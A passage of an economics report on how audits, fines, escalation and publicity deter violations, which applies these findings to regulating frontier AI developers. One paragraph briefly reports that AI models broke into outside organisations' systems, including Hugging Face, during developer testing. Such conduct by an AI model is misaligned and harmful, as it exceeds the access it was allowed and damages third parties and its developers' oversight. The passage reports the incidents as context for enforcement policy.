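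The same question applies to audits of officials who spend public money. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government grants. Villages normally had a 4 percent chance of an audit by the central government. Some villages, chosen at random, were told before construction began that auditors would certainly come.

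To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads, estimate what the materials and labour should have cost, and compare this with the village's accounts. In villages that were not promised an audit, about 28 percent of the reported spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points.

Officials could in theory face prosecution after a bad audit, but the auditors mostly found procedural faults, which are rarely grounds for a criminal case. The auditors also presented their results at an open village meeting, where officials had to face their neighbours, and a village with a bad record risked losing future grants. Because officials faced these risks together, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

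Another part of the experiment tested public pressure without extra government audits. Olken invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages handed out anonymous comment forms. This reduced theft from wages but not from materials, which made up most of the cost, so it had little effect overall. Villagers can easily tell when they have not been paid, but it takes an engineer to tell that a road has too little gravel. Publicity probably had more effect when it came with a professional finding.

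Even when projects were certain to be audited, about a fifth of the spending still went missing. More of the officials' relatives also got jobs on the audited projects, which suggests that officials shifted to favours that auditors were less likely to object to.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's audits had stronger legal consequences. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. It published the reports and passed them to prosecutors and other authorities. Because the lottery drew some municipalities more than once, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could compare the corruption that auditors found in places with and without an earlier audit. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action, such as the conviction of a mayor,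 20 percent more likely.

An audit can reduce corruption in several ways. Voters may replace a corrupt mayor with an honest one, and a mayor may behave better for fear of losing re-election or facing a court case. To separate these effects, Avis, Ferraz and Finan built a model in which mayors weigh what they can steal against the risk to their re-election and the other consequences of exposure. They attribute most of the fall in corruption to those other consequences, chiefly legal ones, and only a small part to elections.

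This is closer to direct evidence for penalties than anything from Gujarat or Norway, because it measures legal action as well as conduct. But the lottery assigned audits, not prosecutions, so the split between legal and electoral effects depends on the model's assumptions about what mayors want and know. Mayors might also fear disgrace or the loss of a later career, which would look much the same in the data as fear of legal action.

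### Comparing the cases

| Case | What changed | What could follow a bad finding | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.2 a year | Usually nothing or a warning; closure mainly for extreme polluters | Compliance up 3.6 points; no clear change in average pollution |
| Norwegian importers, letter | The agency announced more audits | A warning, then sanctions if the firm ignored it | No fewer violations |
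| Norwegian importers, audit | The agency audited the firm the year before | The same | Violations down from 41% to 26% of firms |
| Chinese coal plants | Central inspectors came for about a month | A crackdown while they stayed | Sulfur dioxide down by at least a quarter, then mostly or fully back |
| Indonesian village roads | The chance of an audit rose from 4% to 100% | A public meeting, lost grants, a small risk of prosecution | Missing spending down about 8 points, from 28% |
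| Brazilian municipalities | The municipality had an earlier audit | Publicity and a real risk of legal action | Corruption down 8% |

The effects were not consistently larger where legal penalties were stronger. Missing expenditure in Indonesia fell by nearly a third even though prosecution was unlikely. Corruption in Brazil fell by only 8 percent, although legal action became more common. But the studies measured different things, since Olken compared near-certain audits with very unlikely ones, while the Brazilian study measured what remained of an audit's effect years later.

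The certainty of a visit seems to matter more than the number of visits. The Indonesian officials knew that an auditor would come, and the Chinese plants had inspectors in their city. The Norwegian letter said only that more firms would be audited, and plants in Gujarat received no announcement. The consequences in Indonesia and Brazil also fell on people the auditors could name, such as a village head or a mayor. In Gujarat they fell on the plant, and most violators just got another letter from the board.

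## Do penalties change the behaviour of firms that were not inspected?

Regulators penalise few firms, so the value of a penalty depends largely on how other firms respond to it. Shimshack and Ward measured this response among 217 American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate among all mills in the same state fell by about two-thirds, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill.

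Fines were rare and often modest. The mills broke their limits on two common pollutants 423 times, and the authorities issued 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000 and the smallest was $500. The authorities also sent 44 formal orders and notices without fines, which had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on any others. An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did, and its effect had mostly disappeared by the second year.

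This fits the compliance condition, because the mills' monthly reports already made detection close to certain and another inspection could add little. The comparison is a little biased against inspections, though, because Shimshack and Ward counted the effect of a fine on every mill in the state but that of an inspection only on the mill inspected.

### How one fine can affect a whole state

If managers judge a regulator by its record, as Shimshack and Ward assume, a single fine can nearly double the risk they perceive when fines are rare. Suppose a manager has seen ten violations in the state and one fine, and so estimates the chance of a fine at 10 percent. If the next violation also leads to a fine, the estimate rises to two in eleven, or 18 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls only to 9 percent. Managers at the fined mill learn the same thing about the regulator as managers at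 neighbouring mills, which would explain why the fined mill's response was hardly any stronger.

Managers also have reason to give more weight to recent events, because a regulator's policy can change with local politics or the economy. The effect of a fine should therefore fade over time, and it seems to have done so. The reduction in violations shared by all mills was 64 percent in the first year after a fine and 27 percent in the second, though the second figure is not statistically significant. The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one, since a 10 percent larger fine reduced violations by only about 1 percent.

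To get these estimates, Shimshack and Ward recorded whether each mill broke each limit in each month, and whether its authority had fined any mill, and that mill specifically, in the past year. They adjusted for the season, national trends and lasting differences between states. Because regulators target the worst mills, Shimshack and Ward also relied on changes in enforcement over time rather than differences between mills that faced more or less enforcement. A much cruder comparison gives nearly the same result, with violation rates 62 percent lower in the year after a fine than in other years.

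The main weakness is that the estimate rests on 24 fines from eight authorities. An authority that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in ways the data do not record, such as angry phone calls, and the estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of those other measures. The absolute effect is also small, because an average authority saw about two violations a year, so a cut of two-thirds means one or two fewer.

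The mills' reports may also be inaccurate, since a manager who has just seen a neighbour fined has more reason to hide a violation. Employees who falsified reports risked jail, and the mills did not report worse figures when an inspector was present, even after a recent fine. But this comparison would miss a mill that cleaned up for the visit, and inspectors had to discuss each visit with the managers beforehand. Shimshack and Ward also understood that only about 40 percent of inspections in the industry involved any sampling.

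### Mills that were already complying

*Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) extended the data to 251 mills and 39 fines between 1990 and 2004. Most mills were well below their permit limits. On average, the mills released less than 40 percent of the oxygen-consuming waste and about 30 percent of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. In the simplest model of deterrence, a fine on another mill should not change the behaviour of a mill so far below its limits.

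After a state fined one mill, average discharges at the other mills fell by about 6 percent for oxygen-consuming waste and 8 percent for solids. The dirtier mills generally cut their discharges the most, but the cleanest mills cut theirs too.

A mill that usually discharges well below its limit can still exceed it by accident, because mills treat their waste with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light, so discharges vary from month to month. About half of the violations for oxygen-consuming waste came from mills that typically released less than half of what they were allowed. Aiming for lower discharges gives a manager a margin of safety, which matters more when the regulator seems ready to fine. Consistent with this, the mills with the greatest risk of accidentally releasing too much oxygen-consuming waste responded most. The equipment that treats this waste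 also removes solids, which may be why discharges of solids fell too.

This finding also makes false reporting a less likely explanation, because a mill discharging far less than its limit gains little by lying about it. The effect disappeared when Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines at random among the mills, so a nationwide improvement that happened to coincide with the fines is an unlikely explanation too. The test does not rule out a crackdown within one state as the cause.

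### Other industries and other states

Results from other industries are mostly similar but less consistent. In another report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack (2008) applied a simpler version of the method to data from 1998 to 2006. In the year after a state fined another plant in the same industry, discharges of solids fell by 24 percent at inorganic chemical plants, 20 percent at oil refineries and 5 percent at organic chemical plants, but rose at steel plants.

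Shimshack suggests that regulators may have fined steel plants when the industry's discharges in that state were already getting worse. Steel plants also rarely broke their water limits, so any effect would have been hard to detect. The method worked badly for specific deterrence. It often found that plants performed worse after a regulator acted against them, presumably because regulators act against plants whose performance is already declining. This problem should be smaller for general deterrence, since a regulator's reason for fining one plant usually has little to do with conditions at other plants.

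The effect seems to stop at the state border. Shimshack cites work by Gray and Shadbegian in which plants responded to enforcement against other plants in their own state but not in neighbouring states. This supports the idea that managers learn about their own regulator. If a fine only reminded people that pollution rules exist, it should have had some effect in neighbouring states too.

A penalty in one place can also push pollution somewhere else, which economists call enforcement leakage. A company with mills in several states could move production to the state with the most relaxed regulator, or mills in the strict state might cut their output and rivals elsewhere might fill the orders. Shimshack and Ward cite two studies that make this plausible. In one, firms allocated smaller shares of their production to states with stricter regulation. In the other, a state's spending on environmental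 programmes discouraged companies from locating hazardous-waste plants in that state. Both studies concern strictness in general, so they do not show how much pollution moves after a particular fine. If any does, the fall in violations within the state that imposed the fine overstates the benefit to the country.

### What managers remember

A penalty can deter other firms only if their managers hear about it. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) picked eight severe penalties that the EPA had announced in 2000 and surveyed 233 firms by telephone, each in the same industry and area as one of the cases. One penalty was a 12-month jail sentence for an executive at a Denver electroplating company who had ignored 56 warnings over ten years. Only 42 percent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. Limited news coverage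 may be part of the reason. Only ten of the 40 EPA announcements that the researchers checked were widely covered, and wide coverage usually required a fine above $4 million or a sentence longer than 41 months.

Most managers still had a general sense that penalties happen. Eighty-nine percent could recall at least one fine on another company, and 63 percent said that hearing about such penalties had at some point led their firm to act. Usually the firm reviewed its environmental programme, but about a third had installed new equipment.

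These actions had little to do with calculated risk. Managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, but managers who gave higher estimates of the chance of detection and a fine were not. When asked about the fine for a violation like the one in their industry's case, 68 percent of the managers who gave a figure underestimated it by about a factor of ten.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that most firms were already trying to comply, and that penalties against other firms mainly reminded them to check their own systems. Penalties also reassured them, because a firm that pays for pollution control is at a disadvantage if its competitors can cheat without consequences. Most respondents (85 percent) thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable. In longer interviews by the same researchers, the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement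 mattered far more to managers than individual penalties did (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004, *Motivating Management*).

The survey also has gaps. It asked managers how they saw the risk now, but whether they had acted on it at any time, so a firm that was frightened into buying equipment five years earlier would not be recorded as frightened. It also asked about the risk to a hypothetical violator, which law-abiding managers may not connect with their own plants. Thornton and colleagues accept that news of penalties may matter more when a regulatory programme is young, and American environmental enforcement was already decades old by then.

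The survey is broadly compatible with the paper mill results. If many violations come from neglect, a fine at another firm could reduce them sharply by serving as a reminder, without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. The mills were also large plants in a single industry, whose managers probably heard about each other's fines, whereas about 70 percent of the facilities in the survey had fewer than 100 employees. Formal notices without fines had no effect on other mills, which is some evidence against the reminder explanation, though managers there may not have heard about the notices.

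### Fines in the local news

From 2009, regional offices of the workplace safety agency OSHA issued a press release when the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and sent it to local newspapers and the trade press. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity separately from that of the fine. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000 and has received nearly the same penalty, but is far more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to try to stay below it. Any difference in what inspectors later found at neighbouring workplaces should therefore be due to the press release.

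In Johnson's 2017 working paper, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a fall of 73 percent. Serious accidents also fell. In Johnson's 2022 slides, the effect reached as far as 50 kilometres, and workplaces in that area improved about 75 percent as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

The published article estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The working paper's estimate was at least 40, so the number evidently depends a lot on the method of calculation. Even at the lower figure, a press release takes very little effort for what it achieves.

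It is less clear that the neighbours feared the legal penalty. They improved only in areas where labour unions were strong. If managers had concluded that OSHA was getting tougher, they should have improved elsewhere too. Johnson argues that employers worried that workers with bargaining power would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Strongly unionised areas may differ in other ways, but this suggests that part of the apparent deterrent effect of fines comes from the non-legal consequences of a public finding. The press releases also worked better where local newspapers were healthy, and a summary by the American Economic Association warns that the decline of unions and local news could weaken their effect.

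All of these press releases announced a substantial fine. Nobody has shown that OSHA would get the same response by publicising violations it had not penalised, which reporters and workers may see as less serious.

### An industry with a handful of firms

Penalties seem to affect other firms when those firms hear about them, have the same regulator and think their own situation is similar. There is the least evidence on similarity, because the pollution studies tested only for effects within one industry.

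Frontier AI developers would certainly hear about a penalty imposed on another developer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Its competitor Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had compromised three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure served as a reminder before there was any penalty, since California did not sue OpenAI until November (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

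Firms can learn from each other's penalties even when there are few of them. The average authority in the paper mill study oversaw about nine mills and two violations a year, so those managers also had very few cases to learn from. (Shimshack and Ward left out states with fewer than four major mills, so their results do not cover the smallest groups.) But every mill had numerical limits on the same two pollutants, so a manager could easily see that a neighbour's violation was like one of his or her own. The first penalties in AI might concern a security failure, a misleading safety report or harm to a user. If a developer were fined for one of these, the others would learn little about what would happen to them for another.

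A new regulator also has no record, so its first cases will change firms' expectations more than later ones. Suppose a developer guesses that a violation has a 50 percent chance of being penalised, and is about as sure of this as if it had seen two cases, one of them penalised. One penalty would raise its estimate to 67 percent, and one unpunished violation would lower it to 33 percent. Leaving the first violation unpunished could therefore weaken deterrence as much as a penalty would strengthen it.

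Timing may be a bigger problem. A fine on a paper mill came on average a little over five months after the violation, and its effect on other mills had more than halved by the second year. A dispute with a frontier developer could easily take more than five months to resolve. If the effect fades as quickly in AI, and only one case ends in a penalty every few years, each penalty would have little effect on developers for most of the time before the next one.

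Firm size also matters, but the evidence is mixed on which firms respond more. In interviews by Gunningham and colleagues, small and medium-sized firms were far more worried by deterrence of any kind than large firms were. Yet in the telephone survey, companies with more than 100 employees were more likely than smaller ones to have acted after hearing that another company had been penalised. Perhaps large companies fear fines less but have compliance staff who can act on the news. None of these firms was nearly as valuable as a leading AI developer, so the findings are a rather weak guide to how one would respond.

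Leakage would depend on which models the law covers. If it covers only models trained in the jurisdiction, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. A law that covers every model sold in a large market is harder to avoid, because the developer would have to give up its customers there.

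## Why do many firms comply when fines are rare and small?

Around 1980, US environmental regulators inspected plants infrequently and rarely fined the violations they found, yet most plants were thought to comply most of the time. The economist Winston Harrington pointed this out in 1988, and economists now call it the Harrington paradox because, according to the compliance condition, a firm breaks the rules whenever complying costs more than the expected penalty. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) gives Harrington's figures for Connecticut. In an average year, the state knew of about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which comes to about $6 per known violation.

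Poor data may make compliance look higher than it is. Heyes notes that agencies usually list a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, estimated that only 3 percent of the plants listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Measured compliance also depends on whether researchers count violators or the time spent in violation. An early White House study found that 65 percent of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but that they did so only 11 percent of the time.

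*A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) found a similar pattern in Norway. Between 1997 and 2002, inspectors found at least one violation in 79 percent of their visits but a major one in only 12 percent. The inspections focused on routines and equipment, so many of the minor violations may have caused no extra pollution. High compliance is also a paradox only if complying costs more than the expected penalty, and reliable data on compliance costs are scarce. The published version, *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006), calls the paradox a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

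Still, poor data cannot explain all of the compliance. The American paper mills released less than half the pollution their permits allowed, although regulators fined only about one violation in 18.

### Harrington's two groups

Harrington's explanation was that regulators can get more compliance from a limited fine by treating firms according to their record. In the simplest version, the regulator watches one group of firms lightly and another closely. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group pays nothing but moves to the second. There, violations lead to the maximum fine, and a firm can leave only after an inspector finds it complying.

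The example below uses numbers from a laboratory experiment in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), but leaves out the experiment's small fine in the lightly watched group. Suppose compliance costs a firm $200 a year.

| | Lightly watched | Closely watched |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each year | 20% | 50% |
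| Fine if caught violating | $0 | $300 |
| After a failed inspection | Moves to the closely watched group | Stays |
| After a passed inspection | Stays | 90% chance of leaving |

If the regulator instead kept every firm under close watch permanently, the expected penalty would be $150 a year. That is less than the cost of complying, so the firm would never comply.

With two groups, a closely watched firm that keeps violating still pays an average of $150 a year. If it complies, it spends $200 a year but has a 45 percent chance each year of returning to the lightly watched group, which takes about 2.2 years on average. It can then violate for free for an average of five years before an inspector catches it. A firm that complies only while closely watched therefore spends about $62 a year over the whole cycle, much less than the $150 it would pay if it always violated.

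The firm now complies 31 percent of the time. The regulator inspects it in 29 percent of years instead of 50 percent, and never collects a fine. The records would show partial compliance and no penalties.

However, the threat does not prevent the first violation. The worst that can happen to a lightly watched firm is that it has to start complying, so it is better off not complying until it is caught. The Norwegian importers in Telle's experiment behaved much like this. They ignored the announcement of more audits but improved after an audit left them without a second chance.

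The incentive is stronger if close supervision burdens even firms that comply. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) interpret Harrington's model this way, saying that firms are anxious to be in the lightly inspected group because facing enforcement is itself costly. In the example, the firm would comply all the time only if that burden exceeded $450 a year.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the idea on 114 students, who played the part of firms for real money. In the treatment closest to this example, students complied 11 percent of the time when lightly watched and 63 percent when closely watched, whereas the model predicts 0 and 100 percent. They also violated more often when they had a lower chance of leaving the closely watched group, so the prospect of leaving affected them, though less sharply than the model predicts.

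Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that his result does not necessarily hold without these assumptions.

The model in *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) suggests that a regulator may also tolerate violations in one place in return for compliance in another. Suppose a company has two plants, compliance costs $15 at each, and the maximum fine is $10 per plant. If the regulator fines every violation, the company violates at both plants and pays $20. If the regulator offers to ignore violations at one plant as long as the other complies, the company accepts, because $15 is less than $20. One plant now complies, and the company pays no fines.

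Leniency can also encourage firms to report their own faults. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm that reports a violation must also fix it. Heavy fines for violations would lead firms to hide them, so the regulator keeps those fines low and punishes concealment more severely. Similarly, American paper mills faced modest fines for excess discharges, but employees who falsified the reports could be jailed.

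### Escalation in American air pollution law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses escalation on a large scale, and *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much it matters. A plant with an unresolved violation becomes a regular violator. If its violations are serious or repeated, the agency can label it a high priority violator. The plant then faces deadlines, more inspections and higher fines, and it keeps the label until it resolves every outstanding violation.

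Blundell and colleagues' 2018 working paper describes a Texas oil refinery that was labeled a high priority violator after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants in 2011. The next year, the refinery had a small release similar to earlier ones, and the regulator doubled the fine because of the label. After more releases, the refinery made two investments in pollution control and lost the label in 2013.

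The table shows how the agency treated about 108,000 plants between 2007 and 2013. All figures are per quarter.

| Status | Share of observations | Inspected | Fined | Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 95.6% | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 2.9% | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 1.5% | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

High priority violators are about four times as likely as regular violators to be fined in a given quarter, and their fines are roughly three times as large. This is partly because their violations are worse.

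Blundell and colleagues built a model in which a plant with a violation decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. They inferred the plants' costs from real plants' choices. In the simplest version of the model, an investment was as costly to a plant as a $480,000 fine, and each quarter as a high priority violator was as costly as a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines. The label itself cost more than the average fine that came with it, possibly because it harmed the plant's reputation.

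They then simulated a system in which all violators faced the same fines and the label itself did plants no harm. With total fines unchanged, the damage from pollution rose by 164 percent. To keep the damage at its original level, fines had to rise by 519 percent. In the working paper, which has slightly different totals, the share of plants that complied fell from 94 to 67 percent when total fines stayed the same. Escalation works in the model because plants that can fix their problems cheaply do so while fines are still low, and the others do so when fines rise.

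The estimate of 67 percent is uncertain, with a standard error of almost 12 points. If all plants have the same costs, removing escalation raises pollution damage by only about 21 percent. So differences between firms, which were a problem for Harrington's original result, make escalation more valuable here. The simulation also removes the higher fines and the cost of the label together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

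Steeper escalation would add little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3 percent. Punishing repeat offenders more harshly may also not always be the best policy. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that a regulator trying to minimise violations should concentrate on the firms most likely to respond, which may not be the frequent violators. A plant that violates often because compliance is very expensive may keep doing so even if the fine is larger.

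### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, turned escalation into general advice for regulators. It describes an enforcement pyramid with persuasion at the base. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves up through civil penalties and criminal prosecution to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. Most cases should end near the base.

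The firms in Harrington's model consider only costs, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought that many firms are willing to comply and that punishing them first would waste their goodwill. A severe penalty as a last resort gives the other firms a reason to cooperate. Milder penalties are needed before it because a firm would not believe a threat to close it over a small violation.

Regulators already commonly used persuasion when *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* was published. The paper cites several studies in which cooperation played an important part wherever officials and the people they regulated met often.

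Norway's pollution authority followed a similar sequence. If a firm ignored its warning letter, the authority could impose fines itself, withdraw the firm's permit or ask the police to prosecute. Nyborg and Telle report that the authority considered prosecution after only about 3 percent of inspections, but that every firm it formally accused received a criminal penalty. One manufacturer accepted a fine of more than €500,000 for releasing mercury into a fjord.

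Serious violations rarely persisted. When an inspection led officials to recommend closer monitoring or consider prosecution, the firm's next inspection resulted in a normal or better rating in 76 percent of cases. Only one firm was considered for prosecution twice in a row. Nyborg and Telle conclude that firms behaved much as the standard model predicts, committing many minor violations, which brought light penalties, but few persistent serious ones, which could bring heavy penalties.

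The data fit this account but do not prove it, because some firms would have improved after a bad inspection anyway, and no comparison group received warnings without a threat behind them. The enforcement pyramid also depends on firms believing that the regulator will escalate to harsher penalties if they do not comply.

### Reasons to comply that do not depend on fines

Some managers comply because they think they should. Shimshack describes a survey of 421 marinas and boatyards in the western United States. Operators with conservative attitudes towards government were 16 percent less likely than others to feel a duty to comply, but 13 percent more likely to be seriously concerned about regulatory action. Firms in the same industry can therefore comply for different reasons.

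Heyes points to similar evidence on honest reporting. When researchers estimate how reporting depends on enforcement and then set enforcement to zero in their models, they still predict some reporting. But this prediction often extrapolates beyond the conditions that firms in the data faced.

A firm's sense of duty may also depend on what other firms do. Heyes cites Scholz's argument that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. Managers surveyed by Thornton and colleagues similarly valued penalties on other firms because they did not want competitors to gain by cheating. If so, the regulator may still need to penalise some firms to keep others complying out of duty.

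Firms also comply to avoid bad publicity. The EPA kept a watch list of high priority violators that had not fixed their problems in time. Reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it. Research cited by Blundell and colleagues suggests that the attention from local politicians and environmental groups made being listed more damaging for plants. Newspapers could report that a plant was on the list even if it had not paid a fine.

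Permits and good relations with officials matter too. Most Norwegian manufacturers need a pollution permit to operate legally. Even a warning without a fine can be expensive, because these manufacturers must pay for their own inspections, which can cost up to about €25,000, and may have to hire consultants to prove that they have fixed a violation.

A firm's local standing may also affect its behaviour. Shimshack cites a study of Kansas wastewater plants whose environmental performance varied with local income, unemployment and political affiliation. Firms may also cut pollution to discourage voters from demanding stricter laws. In one study, toxic releases were lower where membership of conservation groups had grown, but the sample was small and consumer demand could also explain this.

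Firms may also comply because they have already paid for pollution-control equipment. Nyborg and Telle note that this equipment is often expensive to install but makes further reductions cheaper, so a firm that owns it saves less money by breaking the limit. This can't be the whole explanation, since many plants in Gujarat had such equipment and still polluted above the limit.

Overestimating the chance or size of a fine is a less convincing explanation for why firms comply. The managers surveyed by Thornton and colleagues mostly underestimated fines, and the plants in Gujarat did not notice most of their extra inspections. Managers could still overestimate the chance that a violation leads to a fine, but none of these studies shows that they do.

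### Certainty and severity

A regulator can strengthen deterrence by penalising more violations or by imposing larger penalties. Research on crime mostly finds that the certainty of a penalty deters more than its size, while some laboratory experiments find the opposite. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014) compared the two for environmental compliance at 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001.

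Earnhart and Friesen measured how much suspended solid waste each plant released relative to its permit. They measured the certainty of sanctions by counting recent federal sanctions on the plant and on similar plants in the same state, and the severity by the average cost of each sanction. Earlier studies had often used inspections to measure certainty, but an inspection may not lead to any penalty. They also let the effect of certainty depend on severity, and vice versa.

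Where enforcement was already strong, both reduced pollution, and certainty reduced it more. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either was associated with more pollution. Where enforcement was moderate, the results were mixed.

Their explanation is that threats can weaken a manager's wish to do the right thing. A simplified version of their model adds this motive to the compliance condition:

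**cost of compliance ≤ expected penalty + value the manager places on complying**

A weak threat of punishment can lead to less compliance than no threat if it reduces a manager's sense of duty. Suppose compliance costs $100 and a manager who faces no threat values doing the right thing at $110, so the firm complies. If the regulator introduces an expected penalty of $20 and the value the manager places on doing the right thing falls to $60, the total is only $80 and the firm stops complying. An expected penalty of $120 would exceed the cost of compliance, so the firm would comply even if the manager felt no duty to.

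The data do not measure managers' motives, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Another possible reason, which Earnhart and Friesen suggest, is that a manager who has just paid a fine may think another is unlikely for a while, or may assume that a regulator busy with other firms has no money left to pursue the manager's own. Their data also cover only federal sanctions, although state agencies did most of the enforcement. State penalties were usually much smaller, but a plant with few federal sanctions nearby may still have faced pressure from state agencies.

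Escalation is consistent with the finding that the certainty of a penalty matters, because a regulator that can't penalise every violation can still make a penalty likely for firms that ignore a warning.

### Can compliance survive without any penalty?

In Harrington's example, no firm pays a fine, but the scheme works only because firms could be fined. If the maximum fine were zero, a closely watched firm would lose nothing by violating and would never comply. Compliance is worthwhile in the closely watched group only if the fine exceeds about $123. This is less than the $200 cost of complying, so with escalation a $150 fine can induce compliance, although it would be too small to do so on its own even if the regulator imposed it for every violation.

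The other arguments for leniency also depend on the threat of a harsher penalty. A company accepts a deal over its two plants only because the regulator could fine both. In Livernois and McKenna's model, firms report their own violations because hiding them could cost more. Even in the enforcement pyramid, unwilling firms listen because the regulator can escalate to harsher penalties if they refuse.

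A firm may comply out of duty, or because compliance is cheap, even if no penalty is possible. Publicity and local pressure can also work without a legal penalty, but they still harm the firm.

The Norwegian importers give a rough idea of how often such motives lead firms to comply. Nearly half of the firms that officials visited passed, although the agency had hardly enforced the rules before the study. Some may have passed only because their products happened to contain nothing illegal. The law also still allowed prison sentences, so even these firms faced some threat of a penalty.

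## When does a fine become a cost of doing business for a very large firm?

A fine becomes a cost of doing business when a firm can expect to pay it and still profit from the violation. Escalation can make up for a low fine only within limits. For a very large firm, the maximum fine the law allows may be trivial. In other cases, the fine needed to deter a violation may be more than the firm could pay.

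### A fixed maximum and a growing firm

If the law sets a maximum fine, breaking a rule pays whenever

**gain from the violation > chance of a penalty × maximum fine**

where the chance of a penalty combines the chances of inspection, detection and punishment. When the maximum is a fixed sum, the right-hand side is the same for every firm, but the gain often grows with the firm's sales. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves 0.1 percent of revenue and that half of violations lead to the maximum fine. The table compares a maximum of $10 million with one of 1 percent of revenue.

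| Revenue | Gain from violating | Expected penalty, $10m maximum | Expected penalty, 1% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $1m | $5m | $5m |
| $10bn | $10m | $5m | $50m |
| $100bn | $100m | $5m | $500m |

The fixed maximum fine deters only the smallest firm. More inspections would not deter the largest firm, because it would still be $90 million better off even if it were certain to pay the $10 million fine.

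Skipping a safety report saves a large company little more than a small one, so a fine that makes small firms file should work on large ones too. A fixed maximum fine is a bigger problem for rules that limit sales or delay a product, because companies that sell more lose more by obeying them.

### Penalties beyond what a firm can pay

Without a legal maximum, the firm's own wealth still limits the fine. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, calls this problem the "deterrence trap". To deter a firm, a fine must be at least as large as the gain divided by the chance of a penalty, so fines can work only if

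**gain ÷ chance of a penalty ≤ what the firm can pay**

In Coffee's example, a corporation with $10 million in wealth could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of getting caught is 8 percent, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the corporation has. At 10 percent, a fine of $10 million would be just enough. Better monitoring can therefore deter a firm that couldn't pay a higher fine.

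Coffee thought the trap was common because many corporate crimes are easy to hide. People who buy a carcinogenic product, for example, may never learn what harmed them. Coffee also doubted that many corporations could pay $100 million, but the largest technology companies can now pay far more. The trap depends on how the gain compares with the firm's wealth, not on size alone. A company worth $1 trillion that could gain $1 billion escapes the trap if its chance of a penalty is above 0.1 percent. A company is harder to deter if complying would mean withdrawing its only important product.

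Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, starts from the harm a firm might cause, not from what it gains. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. In the same way, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The problem arises when

**harm > what the firm can pay**

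A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause may take on too much risk and spend too little on safety. Suppose a firm has $1 billion and an accident would cause $10 billion of harm. A safeguard costs $15 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard reduces the expected harm by $100 million, but it reduces the firm's expected loss by only $10 million because the firm can lose no more than $1 billion, so the firm does not buy it.

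Shavell shows that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing. In the example, the safeguard would then remove the firm's whole expected liability of $20 million, so the firm would buy it. Courts would need evidence of the firm's precautions, and an audit could provide it.

A regulator can also check for the safeguard before any accident and fine firms that lack it. The fine multiplied by the chance of a penalty then has to match only the safeguard's $15 million cost. If that chance is 50 percent, a $30 million fine is enough, even though the possible harm is $10 billion. Inspections and fines can therefore still work when the potential harm far exceeds a firm's wealth, provided the regulator knows which precautions to check.

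### DuPont's incinerator

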